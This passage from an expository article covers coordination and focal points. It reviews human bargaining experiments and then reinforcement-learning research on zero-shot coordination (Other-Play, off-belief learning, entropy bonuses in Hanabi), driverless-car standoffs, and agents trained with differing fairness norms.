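| £6 and £5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| £8 and £3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| £10 and £1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

Conflict of interest weakened the spatial cue, but a small conflict didn't eliminate its effect. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, more than three quarters of players claimed the nearer one. The cue still produced a significant improvement at £8 and £3, but not at £10 and £1. It helped players avoid getting nothing, though the more valuable disc went to whoever was closer to it.

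*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) offers several reasons why closeness still helped players coordinate when their interests conflicted, while the letter X did not. Players at the bargaining table think about which objects to claim, whereas players in Crawford and colleagues' games compare two complete divisions, both visibly unequal. Closeness also links particular objects with particular people, which may remind players of ownership. The instructions reinforce this with words such as "claim" and "agreement". The games differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

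In Bach or Stravinsky, the players prefer different outcomes and one of them ends up with less. A later experiment separated these two features with the "pizza night" game. Both of its equilibria favour the same player by the same amount, so the payoffs are unequal but the players have no conflict over which equilibrium to choose. People coordinated better in this game than in Bach or Stravinsky, even when one player would get 17 and the other 4, but not as well as when payoffs were equal. Both conflict and inequality therefore reduce coordination, but conflict reduces it more.

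In another bargaining-table experiment, players who knew only their own values, and so didn't know whether their interests conflicted, followed the cue to claim the nearer disc less often than players who knew that they were in conflict. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small.

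### Equal chances or equal money

Some cues come from the payoffs themselves, which can make two different divisions look fair. Alvin Roth and colleagues studied this by having two players bargain for a limited time over 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize could be larger for one player than for the other. If the players didn't agree in time, both got nothing.

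Suppose player 1 could win $20 and player 2 could win $5. If they split the 100 tickets equally, each has a 50% chance of winning, so player 1 expects $10 and player 2 expects $2.50. If player 1 takes 20 tickets and player 2 takes 80, each expects $4. Nash's solution is the equal split of tickets, because his solution doesn't depend on the units in which each player measures a win.

According to Isoni and colleagues' review, people often split the tickets equally when each knew only their own prize, and often equalised the expected money when both knew both prizes. Roth and Keith Murnighan then varied who knew what, and found that the agreement depended on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. If so, agreements tended towards equal expected money, and if not, towards equal chances of winning. This makes sense if a player needs to know about an inequality to object to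 it.

In the example, equalising the money gives player 2 an extra $1.50 and costs player 1 $6. Whether a split is equal also depends on what the players are counting. In another version, the experimenters stated the prizes in chips and didn't tell either player what the other's chips were worth. The players tended to equalise the expected number of chips, even though this might not give them equal money. As in Schelling's tax game, people applied a principle of fairness to the quantities they were shown.

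Mehta, Starmer and Sugden created a similar conflict with playing cards in 1992. Each of two players received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and each player wrote down how much of that money to demand. The players got what they demanded only if their two demands added up to no more than £10. When each held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces, which would give them £7.50 and £2.50.

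About half the players in each of these unequal positions demanded £5. A third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, but just 12% of those with three aces asked for £7.50. Another 24% of those with three aces asked for £6, a round number between an equal split and one proportional to the aces held. The cards thus influenced the division even though each ace was worthless without the rest, but most players with three aces asked for less than their proportional share.

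Equal divisions are also common in the ordinary ultimatum game, which has only a proposer and a responder. Average offers are typically 40–50% of the money, and an even split is the most common offer. Responders often reject offers below 20%. An even split may be a focal point, and Misyak and Chater note that it is also what virtual bargainers would agree to. But people might choose it because they dislike inequality, feel guilty about disappointing someone or follow a social norm. Labels test salience more cleanly, since few people care about the letter X for its own sake.

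### The boobytrap test

Misyak and Chater tested virtual bargaining with their own Boobytrap game, a prisoner's dilemma in which players can give up 1 point to set a trap that severely punishes a defector. Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played in a single session on networked computers. They had a new anonymous partner for each game and saw the result when it ended. Each student received £5 plus up to £7, depending on the result of one randomly chosen game.

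Participants first played four simpler games 20 times each in random order. One was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In another, both players could only cooperate or set the trap. In the remaining two, one player could cooperate or defect while the other could cooperate or set the trap. Participants then played the full game ten times. The buttons had no names such as "cooperate" or "trap", so players had to base their choices on the payoffs.

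| Game | Cooperate | Defect | Set the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.5% | 92.5% | — |
| Both can cooperate or set the trap | 99.7% | — | 0.3% |
| One can defect, the other can set the trap: potential defector | 86.1% | 13.9% | — |
| One can defect, the other can set the trap: potential trapper | 67.5% | — | 32.5% |
| Full game | 69.4% | 8.9% | 21.7% |

The Nash equilibrium of the full game, in which both players defect, never occurred in 90 pairings. Players set traps well over 7% of the time, the rate needed to deter defection, so cooperating was the sensible choice even for a selfish player. Against opponents who behaved like this group, a defector would average about 8 points and a cooperator about 28. Self-interest can therefore explain the low rate of defection, but not the traps, because cooperating always earns 1 point more than setting a trap.

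The results count against simple carelessness as the reason people set traps. Setting a trap lost a player exactly 1 point in the games with and without defection, but people almost never set one in the game without it. If people simply made mistakes more often when the loss was smaller, they would have set traps at the same rate in both games. Random mistakes are still a possible explanation, because people set traps less often than they cooperated, as theories of noisy choice require. Misyak and Chater's proposed test with a weaker trap would be more decisive.

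Spite fits the results better than carelessness does, because a trap can hurt someone only if that person can defect. Misyak and Chater proposed a coin-toss test that could distinguish spite from virtual bargaining, but they left it for later work.

The results could also reflect learning. The same 18 people met repeatedly, though without knowing whom they were facing, so a defector who was trapped could learn to defect less in later games. Defection in the simpler trap games fell from 23% in the first half of the experiment to 7% in the second. But it was already below 25% the first time people saw these games, compared with 72% in the first prisoner's dilemma, so learning can't explain the whole difference. One session with 18 students is also little evidence for a theory about how people reason.

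### Moving first and speaking first

Experiments with messages show how much a player can gain from being the one who sends the message. In 1993, Russell Cooper and colleagues used a version of Bach or Stravinsky that paid 600 points to the player who got their favourite outcome and 200 to the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists on their favourite three quarters of the time, so they should reach player 1's favourite 3/4 × 1/4 = 19% of the time. Without messages, players did reach it 19% of the time.

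When player 1 could send a message about their plans, the players reached player 1's favourite outcome 96% of the time. At that rate, player 1 averages at least 576 points and player 2 at least 192. Each would expect 150 in the mixed equilibrium, so the message helps both players, but player 1 gets nearly all of the gain. This agrees with the group's 1989 finding that one-way talk works best, and with Farrell's prediction that two speakers may announce conflicting plans.

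Some of the speaker's advantage came just from being different from the other player. In one variation, player 1 chose first but player 2 didn't learn the choice. The players knew no more about each other's actions than if they had chosen at the same time, yet they reached player 1's favourite outcome 62% of the time. In another, only player 1 could opt out of the game, for a payment too small to be worth taking, and they reached that outcome 63% of the time. People apparently treated any difference between the players as a hint about who should get more.

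Such distinctions can reproduce prejudice. Håkan Holm told Swedish students whether their partner was male or female before they played Bach or Stravinsky. Both men and women insisted on their own favourite more often when their partner was a woman. This made it easier for a man and a woman to coordinate, usually on the man's favourite, but harder for two women. A study with Americans found the effect only among female participants. Since Holm used the players' real gender, the results may reflect attitudes to women as well as an attempt to coordinate.

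People behave differently when both sides can make proposals. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), players at the bargaining table had 90 seconds to negotiate by changing their claims, which both could see. They rarely left money unclaimed, and they usually chose the least unequal of the divisions that used all of it. Location mattered mainly when several divisions met both conditions, and then it influenced who got the larger share. This limits Schelling's argument that the clues people use in silence, such as location, will also settle open bargaining.

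### Taking turns

Repeated play gives people another way to share an unequal prize. In *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024), pairs played the same game for 30 rounds without talking. In each round, each player decided whether to press a button that stole points from the other. If only one player pressed it, both also received a large bonus. The payoffs in the second experiment were as follows:

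| | Player 2 presses | Player 2 doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 presses | −1, −1 | 7, 3 |
| Player 1 doesn't press | 3, 7 | 1, 1 |

Each player wanted to be the one who pressed, but both did better if only one did. If the same player pressed every time, that player would earn 210 points and the other 90. If they alternated, each would earn 150. They could also use a coloured die that both saw before each round. Each player had a colour, red or blue, so without being told to, they could tacitly agree that a player would press when their own colour came up. The die would then work like a fair coin toss.

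In the first experiment (118 people analysed), the die could also land on yellow, which was neither player's colour. According to model-based estimates, people pressed 72% of the time when their own colour came up, 58% when yellow came up and 45% when their partner's colour came up. The proportion of pairs who won the bonus rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last.

The second experiment, with 126 people in the analysis, compared three dice. The table shows how many pairs followed a consistent plan for at least 24 rounds and how often pairs won the bonus on average. The last column is based on the percentage of the 30 rounds in which each player was the only one to press. It shows the average gap between the two players' percentages, in percentage points.

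| Colours on the die | Pairs using colours | Pairs alternating | Pairs in which one always pressed | Rounds with the bonus | Gap between players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 5 | 2 | 3 | 68% | 25 points |
| Green and yellow | 4 | 1 | 3 | 65% | 27 points |
| Yellow only | — | 6 | 5 | 73% | 34 points |

People with no useful die still coordinated, but less equally. A gap of 34 percentage points means that one player pressed alone in about ten more rounds than the other, a difference worth about 41 points. Le Pargneux and colleagues account for this inequality by subtracting the gap from the success rate. On this measure, the yellow die scores 39 and the red and blue die scores 43, although pairs with the yellow die won the bonus more often. Of the 29 pairs that followed a consistent plan, 11 settled on the one in which the same player always got more.

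Le Pargneux and colleagues also tested a model inspired by virtual bargaining, in which each player notices several possible plans, such as following the colours or alternating, and keeps count of how often the partner presses in each kind of round. The player then becomes more likely to press in the kinds where the partner usually doesn't. In the second experiment, the model reproduced 73.6% of people's choices, compared with 59.7% for a simple reinforcement-learning model, in which people repeat actions that have brought high rewards.

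This is weaker evidence for imagined bargaining than it may seem. The reinforcement-learning model couldn't use the colour or whether the round was odd or even, so it couldn't learn the plans that many pairs used. The winning model tracks patterns in the partner's behaviour and includes no negotiation. A person could track those patterns without thinking about what the two of them would agree to. Le Pargneux and colleagues plan to compare the winning model with more sophisticated models of learning and level-*k* reasoning.

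### Leaving money on the table

Isoni and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an experiment that separates individual from team reasoning more sharply. They ran it at about the same time as the original bargaining-table study, with 100 different people from the University of East Anglia. It used the same 24 arrangements of discs, but if both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc and kept any they had claimed alone.

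Under this rule, players can never lose by claiming everything. Claiming an extra disc wins its value if the other player leaves it and doesn't change their payoff if the other player claims it too. Players at every level above zero in a level-*k* model should therefore claim all the discs, whatever they think level-0 players do. If both do so, they get nothing. Team reasoners would look for a way to divide all the discs as equally as possible, and each would claim only one share.

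Across the 24 games, between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything. Most of the others claimed exactly one of the shares in the least unequal division. The players fell into two groups, 41 who claimed everything in most games and 45 who usually claimed a single share. Few took the same approach in every game, which suggests that the same person can reason in different ways.

Spatial cues helped the people who did not claim every disc. When there was a £5 disc near each player, 51 people claimed only one, and Isoni and colleagues calculate that about 85% of them must have taken the nearer one. The overall gain was small because so many others claimed both. Efficiency averaged 43.4% in games with spatial cues and 39.6% in those without. In the games where closeness gave one player a larger share, the favoured player's expected payoff was £2.47 and the other's was £2.01.

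People who claimed only one disc weren't necessarily reasoning as a team. When each player had a £5 disc nearby, about 92% of people claimed the disc on their own side, whether or not they also claimed the other. Leaving the partner's disc therefore cost a player only about 38p on average. When both discs were in the middle, claiming only one cost more, about £1.28, but 51 people still did so.

Isoni and colleagues argue that a dislike of inequality can't fully explain such restraint, especially when people claimed the smaller of two unequal shares. Simple kindness is harder to rule out. In the game with both discs in the middle, claiming the second disc would have gained a player £1.28 on average but cost their partner about £3.73. Someone who cared a little over a third as much about their partner's money as about their own would have left it unclaimed, without asking what the two of them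 should do together or imagining an agreement. People with any of these reasons could have made the same claims, so the claims alone don't show which reason they had.

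## Reinforcement learners that meet unfamiliar partners

The people in these experiments had never met their partners, but they shared a language and years of practice at dividing things with others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with neither. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In this way it learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. For two-agent tasks, developers often use self-play, in which the agent practises with a copy of itself or with a single training partner.

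Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In two-player games of pure conflict, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one an agent learns, but in cooperative tasks it often does. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by both swerving left or both swerving right. One training run may settle on left and another on right, and each works perfectly in training. If robots from separate runs meet at random, they crash half the time.

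Researchers detect such private conventions by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what agents earn with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is what they earn with independently trained agents. A large gap means the agents rely on habits a stranger doesn't share. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of closing this gap when agents first meet, before they can adapt to each other. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule developers should all use if they build agents separately and can't agree on strategies in advance.

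### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two agents each pull one and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The agents have no shared names or positions for the levers, so they can't agree on "the one on the left".

Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, since 1 is more than 0.9. They could settle on any of the nine, so two agents from separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine and expect about 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both agents can identify it without help and earn 0.9 every time by choosing it. Team reasoners face the same choice when they take the starred card.

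Training an agent to respond to a population of self-play agents wouldn't solve the problem because, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, the best response is to pick one of the nine levers at random. The agents reach the better outcome only if developers train all of them to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues proposed a learning rule called Other-Play. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies (π¹, π²) with the highest expected reward *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

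E<sub>φ</sub>[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))],

the average reward when a symmetry φ, drawn at random with equal odds, relabels the partner's policy. In practice, the developer shuffles the labels separately for each agent at the start of every training game. A habit that depends on a particular label then stops paying.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative task in which each agent may see only part of the situation. Both agents receive the reward shown.

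| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping A and B leaves the game unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry. Self-play finds "both choose A" or "both choose B" and earns 2. Under Other-Play, an agent that always chooses A faces a partner who chooses A or B with equal probability, so it earns 0 on average. Choosing C always yields 1, so Other-Play selects C. The agents earn 1 point less with their training partners than they would under self-play, but they avoid losing 2 with half of the strangers they meet.

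The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. They try to lay down cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues used permutations of the colours as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the neural network's design and the random starting point. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was ready to play.

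| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods performed about equally well in self-play, but the standard agents could barely play with each other. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card". Other-Play made agents much better at playing with each other and barely lowered their self-play performance. Card prediction alone helped even more, so colour codes were only part of the problem.

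Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so success with such similar agents is a poor guide to success with people.

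### When several policies tie

Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Reshuffling the colours can't disrupt this convention, because the hint means the same thing whatever its colour.

Treutlein and colleagues defined a label-free coordination game, in which each developer receives the same task with its labels shuffled at random, trains a team using an agreed algorithm, and contributes one agent from that team. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best algorithm for this setting, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can fail when several incompatible policies tie for the best Other-Play score.

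Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round the agents get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's choice after the first round. With no labels to use, they have to pull at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they pull at random again. Either plan averages 0.5 if both agents follow it, because half the time they match in the first round and are then sure of 1 more. If one agent repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5. Separate training runs produced the two plans about equally often, so a random pairing averages about 0, no better than pulling at random throughout.

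One remedy is to train many policies, score each with a function that all the developers share, and keep the one that scores highest. Treutlein and colleagues scored policies with a neural network with fixed random settings, and cross-play scores came close to the best possible. They also proved that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game. But they considered an arbitrary scoring function a poor solution, because developers who can share one could just as well have shared an arbitrary convention. They preferred tie-breaks with a natural justification. For example, repeating is simpler than switching and follows precedent.

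Sometimes no natural tie-break is available. In another of their games, one of the two agents has an extra task in the last round, so the agents can be told apart. The best policies under Other-Play use this difference to decide which agent changes levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues thought the choice of agent was arbitrary and would have preferred both agents to keep randomising. Cooper and colleagues' experiments showed that people often do what Other-Play does here.

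They concluded that developers should be free to agree on general ideas for an algorithm but not on code, settings or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

### Taking hints literally

A year after Other-Play, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. Suppose a partner in Hanabi says that one of your cards is green. If the two of you only ever mention the colour of cards that are ready to play, you know that you should play it, but a stranger in your place would know only that it is green.

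An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns from a hint only what the hint literally states. But it expects future actions to follow the sensible policy it is learning. A level-1 player, by contrast, expects its partner to act randomly in the future too, so it has little reason to give a hint that the partner won't use. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the method produces only one policy. Independent developers who use it with the same settings should therefore arrive at the same policy.

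In Hanabi, agents that used no conventions scored 20.92. The developers could then repeat the process, with a second level of agents interpreting past actions as if the first level had taken them, and so on. Agents at these higher levels again infer what a partner meant, but every training run adds these inferences in the same order. Forkel and colleagues later trained six levels, and the agents scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play.

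Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that a literal-minded agent would also disregard a convention that the partners had worked out during the game. They call this under-coordination, but think it is preferable to over-coordination, in which an agent relies on an arbitrary convention that its partner doesn't share.

### Rewarding randomness

Forkel and colleagues found that an ordinary learning algorithm could do as well as these specialised ones if they changed a single setting, the entropy bonus. This commonly used bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices more evenly. They made it much larger than usual, then removed the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action.

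The game with actions A, B and C shows why this can work. Against a partner who acts almost at random, A and B each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while C earns 1. With a large bonus, every learner therefore favours C, whatever it did at first. Forkel and colleagues proved that in any task of this kind, a large enough bonus leads all training runs to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries.

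The effect in Hanabi was dramatic, especially with more players.

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30. Each row is based on only four or five training runs, but the differences between the small-bonus and large-bonus results are far greater than the variation between runs.

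The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version also covered learning from noisy samples, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake. In practice, the method failed in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play well.

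It would fail in the lever game too. Against a partner who pulls levers at random, each lever that pays 1 earns 0.10 on average, and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. A bonus large enough to make all runs agree therefore steers the learners towards the nine levers they can't tell apart instead of the 0.9 lever, which they could agree on. A level-1 player passes over the starred card for the same reason. Respecting a game's symmetries ensures that agents are compatible but doesn't ensure that they find the best outcome available.

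### What counts as a stranger

Two 2025 papers also narrowed the gap in Hanabi. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a way to learn symmetries for Other-Play, including some that go beyond relabelling. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* reports a self-play agent that scores about as well with independently trained versions of itself as with its training partner.

A high cross-play score can mean different things in different games. Another popular test was Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents failed in the original game mostly because strangers led them into situations they had never seen in training, not because their conventions clashed. They built a new version in which the cooks have different information and chance plays a part. Agents need more than experience of every situation to do well in it,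 and some tasks require partners to work out a code as they play.

Symmetries alone don't give agents a shared code. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore adds a signal from the game itself, which is what both agents are attending to. This brings the field closer to Schelling's focal points, which Other-Play had deliberately excluded by assuming that agents share no labels.

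The unfamiliar partners in most of these tests are also similar to the agents they meet, because researchers usually run the same code several times with different random seeds and pair the resulting agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes Other-Play look better than it is. They wrote 22 versions of the algorithm that differed in details such as the network and the learning rate schedule, and trained each eight times on Yokai. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the details made no meaningful difference.

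This is reassuring, but it covers only one game and one algorithm, Other-Play, and a single team wrote all the versions. Companies that build competing products may not agree on a learning rule.

### Standoffs between driverless cars

Driverless cars are an obvious place to look for coordination failures outside the laboratory, because several companies run them on the same streets. Hayler and colleagues cite a July 2024 video of two Waymo cars as a real case of failing to break a tie. Similar clips appear regularly, but most show very little.

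DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes the closest match to the theory, a TikTok video of two Waymos that met on a street with room for only one and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video in which two Waymos sat still at an intersection in Miami Beach for a few seconds before one moved. A pause that short could be ordinary caution.

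A better-documented case has a different explanation, a minor collision. In December 2025, millions of people watched a video of three Waymos blocking a San Francisco street. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning on a dead-end street. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, adds that the video captured only the aftermath and that staff drove the cars away. The cars may have failed to coordinate before they touched, but the video doesn't show that.

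Cars can also stop because they are waiting for a remote operator. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains that Waymos request remote guidance when a traffic light isn't working, and that these requests overwhelmed the operators when a whole section of a city lost power. Waymo concluded that in such conditions a car should sometimes treat the intersection as a four-way stop and proceed, relying on a convention that human drivers already know.

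All these cases involve cars from one company, so they resemble self-play more than cross-play. Two copies of the same system can still get stuck if they meet in mirror-image positions and both wait or both advance. The best example of a meeting between cars from different companies is from Austin in November 2026. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a passenger's account of a driverless Tesla that came nose to nose with one Waymo while another waited behind it. By that account, the Waymo in front had turned into the wrong lane. Traffic rules already determined which car should be in that lane, so the standoff began with a driving error rather than a choice between equally good conventions.

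None of these reports includes the cars' records of why they stopped. Viral videos can't show how often standoffs happen relative to the number of rides, and Waymo was providing 450,000 paid rides a week by December 2025. Zhou notes that the federal crash data don't separate collisions between driverless cars from collisions with human drivers. The clips show that driverless cars sometimes block each other, but not whether incompatible training was the cause or whether one company's cars give way more often than another's.

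### Impartiality without agreement

In the lever game, Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai, the agents share a single reward. Hayler and colleagues treat this as part of the definition of zero-shot coordination. No agent can gain at another's expense in these games, so a cross-play score measures compatibility, not fairness.

The methods still have something in common with fairness, since a policy that ignores arbitrary labels can't favour an agent just because the developer called it player 1. Nash similarly required equal gains in symmetric situations, and Treutlein and colleagues note that Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection also ignores labels.

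When interests conflict, this kind of impartiality isn't enough on its own for players to coordinate reliably. In the (3, 2)/(2, 3) concert game, swapping both the players and the concerts leaves the game unchanged. A rule that respects this symmetry must give each player the same probability *p* of choosing their own favourite. If they choose independently, each expects 3*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 5*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1.25. The only such rule that is also an equilibrium is the inefficient mixed one.

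A shared fair coin would provide that help. Taking turns can too, but it brings back the problem of ties. Suppose the players meet twice and match at Bach the first time by chance, which gives them 3 and 2. Their totals will be 6 and 4 if both repeat their choice, or 5 and 5 if both switch. Both plans treat the players alike beforehand, because either player could have been the one who got 3, so shuffling labels doesn't favor either plan. An agent that prefers the simpler plan would repeat, and an agent that prefers equal totals would switch. If these two agents met, they would fail to match the second time and end with 3 and 2.

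In the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game, swapping the players changes the payoffs, so the game lacks this symmetry. If developers extended Other-Play to this game, relabelling would not limit which concert the agents chose, and the choice would depend on the welfare function the developers had trained them to maximise. Halving player 1's rewards makes the game symmetric, so whether the method treated the two players alike would depend on the units in which a developer wrote the rewards.

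## Learners with conflicting interests

Two cooperative agents can fail to coordinate when they disagree about which outcome is fair, a problem called normative disagreement. Before 2021, research on cooperation between learners mostly used games with a single obvious cooperative outcome. Stastny and colleagues instead trained agents separately on games with several defensible outcomes, then paired them.

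### Training for different norms

Each agent acts for a principal, such as a company, that trains it. The two principals do not agree on a norm, meaning a welfare function to follow. Each agent knows its own rewards and the other agent's.

The experiments use two welfare functions. One is the sum of the two agents' rewards, and the other subtracts from that sum a penalty of *β* times the gap between their recent rewards. In a single round of the concert game, the second function gives 5 − 3*β* at Bach and 4 at Stravinsky, so Stravinsky scores higher if *β* is above 1/3.

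Stastny and colleagues used a repeated version of the concert game and the asymmetric Coin Game as bargaining problems. In the asymmetric Coin Game, joint coins benefit one agent more than the other. For comparison, they used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the ordinary Coin Game, an agent gets 1 for any coin but loses 2 if its partner takes a coin of its colour, so agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

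They tested two learning algorithms. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own reward and treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA learner also estimates how its adjustment will affect the partner's next learning step, so it can learn that cooperating now makes the partner more cooperative later.

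The second algorithm is a form of tit-for-tat built on a chosen welfare function:

1. In training, the agent learns a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the welfare function.
2. It also learns a punishment policy, which makes its partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, it compares the reward its partner gets with what the partner would have got by cooperating, and keeps a running total of the partner's extra gains.
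4. If the total shows that the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it for a time, then cooperates again.

### When the norms differ

To compare games, Stastny and colleagues scored a complete failure to cooperate as 0 and an outcome that is optimal under at least one of the welfare functions as 1. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, independently trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

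In the concert game, each LOLA agent coordinated well with its training partner. But different runs settled on different outcomes, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate, even though nobody had given them a norm.

The table shows scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. The last row and column are for agents that can follow either norm.

| First agent's norm | Partner: sum | Partner: less inequality | Partner: either |
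|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents followed different norms, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because their roles differ. An agent that gains less from the joint coins will sometimes take a coin of its own if it follows the norm against inequality. A partner that maximises the sum of both payoffs can mistake this for defection and punish it, as Stastny and colleagues observed. If the agents swap norms, the disadvantaged one sticks to the joint coins, so its partner has nothing to punish.

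The experiment shows what can happen when norms differ, but it does not measure how often real developers would choose different norms. Stastny and colleagues discarded concert-game runs in which agents trained to maximise the sum of payoffs learned the more equal outcome. In the asymmetric Coin Game, most LOLA agents reached fairly equal outcomes, and agents with different implicit norms did little worse together than agents with the same norm.

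### Agents that can switch norms

In the concert game, ordinary tit-for-tat can't respond to normative disagreement. An agent that goes to a different concert from its partner gains nothing, so the partner doesn't detect defection and has no reason to change. Each agent keeps going to its own concert, and both get 0 every round.

Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function and, if so, picks again from its own list. It punishes the partner only if no acceptable welfare function explains the behaviour.

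Suppose both agents accept both norms but start with their own principal's favourite. They fail to match in the first round. If each then picks a norm at random after every failure, they have an even chance of matching in each later round, so they waste two rounds on average, including the first. If each instead picks its principal's favourite 90% of the time, the chance of matching falls to 18% and they waste about five and a half rounds.

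In the concert game, norm-adaptive agents came close to the best possible payoffs, and coordination failed only when their lists of norms had none in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when the agent that disliked inequality accepted both norms, and to 0.91 when the agent that maximised the sum accepted both instead. One flexible agent can therefore be enough, though the size of the improvement depends on which agent is flexible.

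### Flexibility invites exploitation

An agent that accepts several norms ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. The table shows the average payoffs per round in the concert game once the agents have matched. If both are flexible and choose evenly, they settle on each concert half the time.

| | Player 2 accepts either norm | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
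|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either norm | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal would like to deploy an agent that insists on its favourite norm while the other's agent is flexible. This has the same structure as Chicken, so deciding how flexible to make the agents is a new bargaining problem for the principals. An agent that only puts extra weight on its favourite norm gains a smaller advantage than one that insists, and two such agents take longer to match each other.

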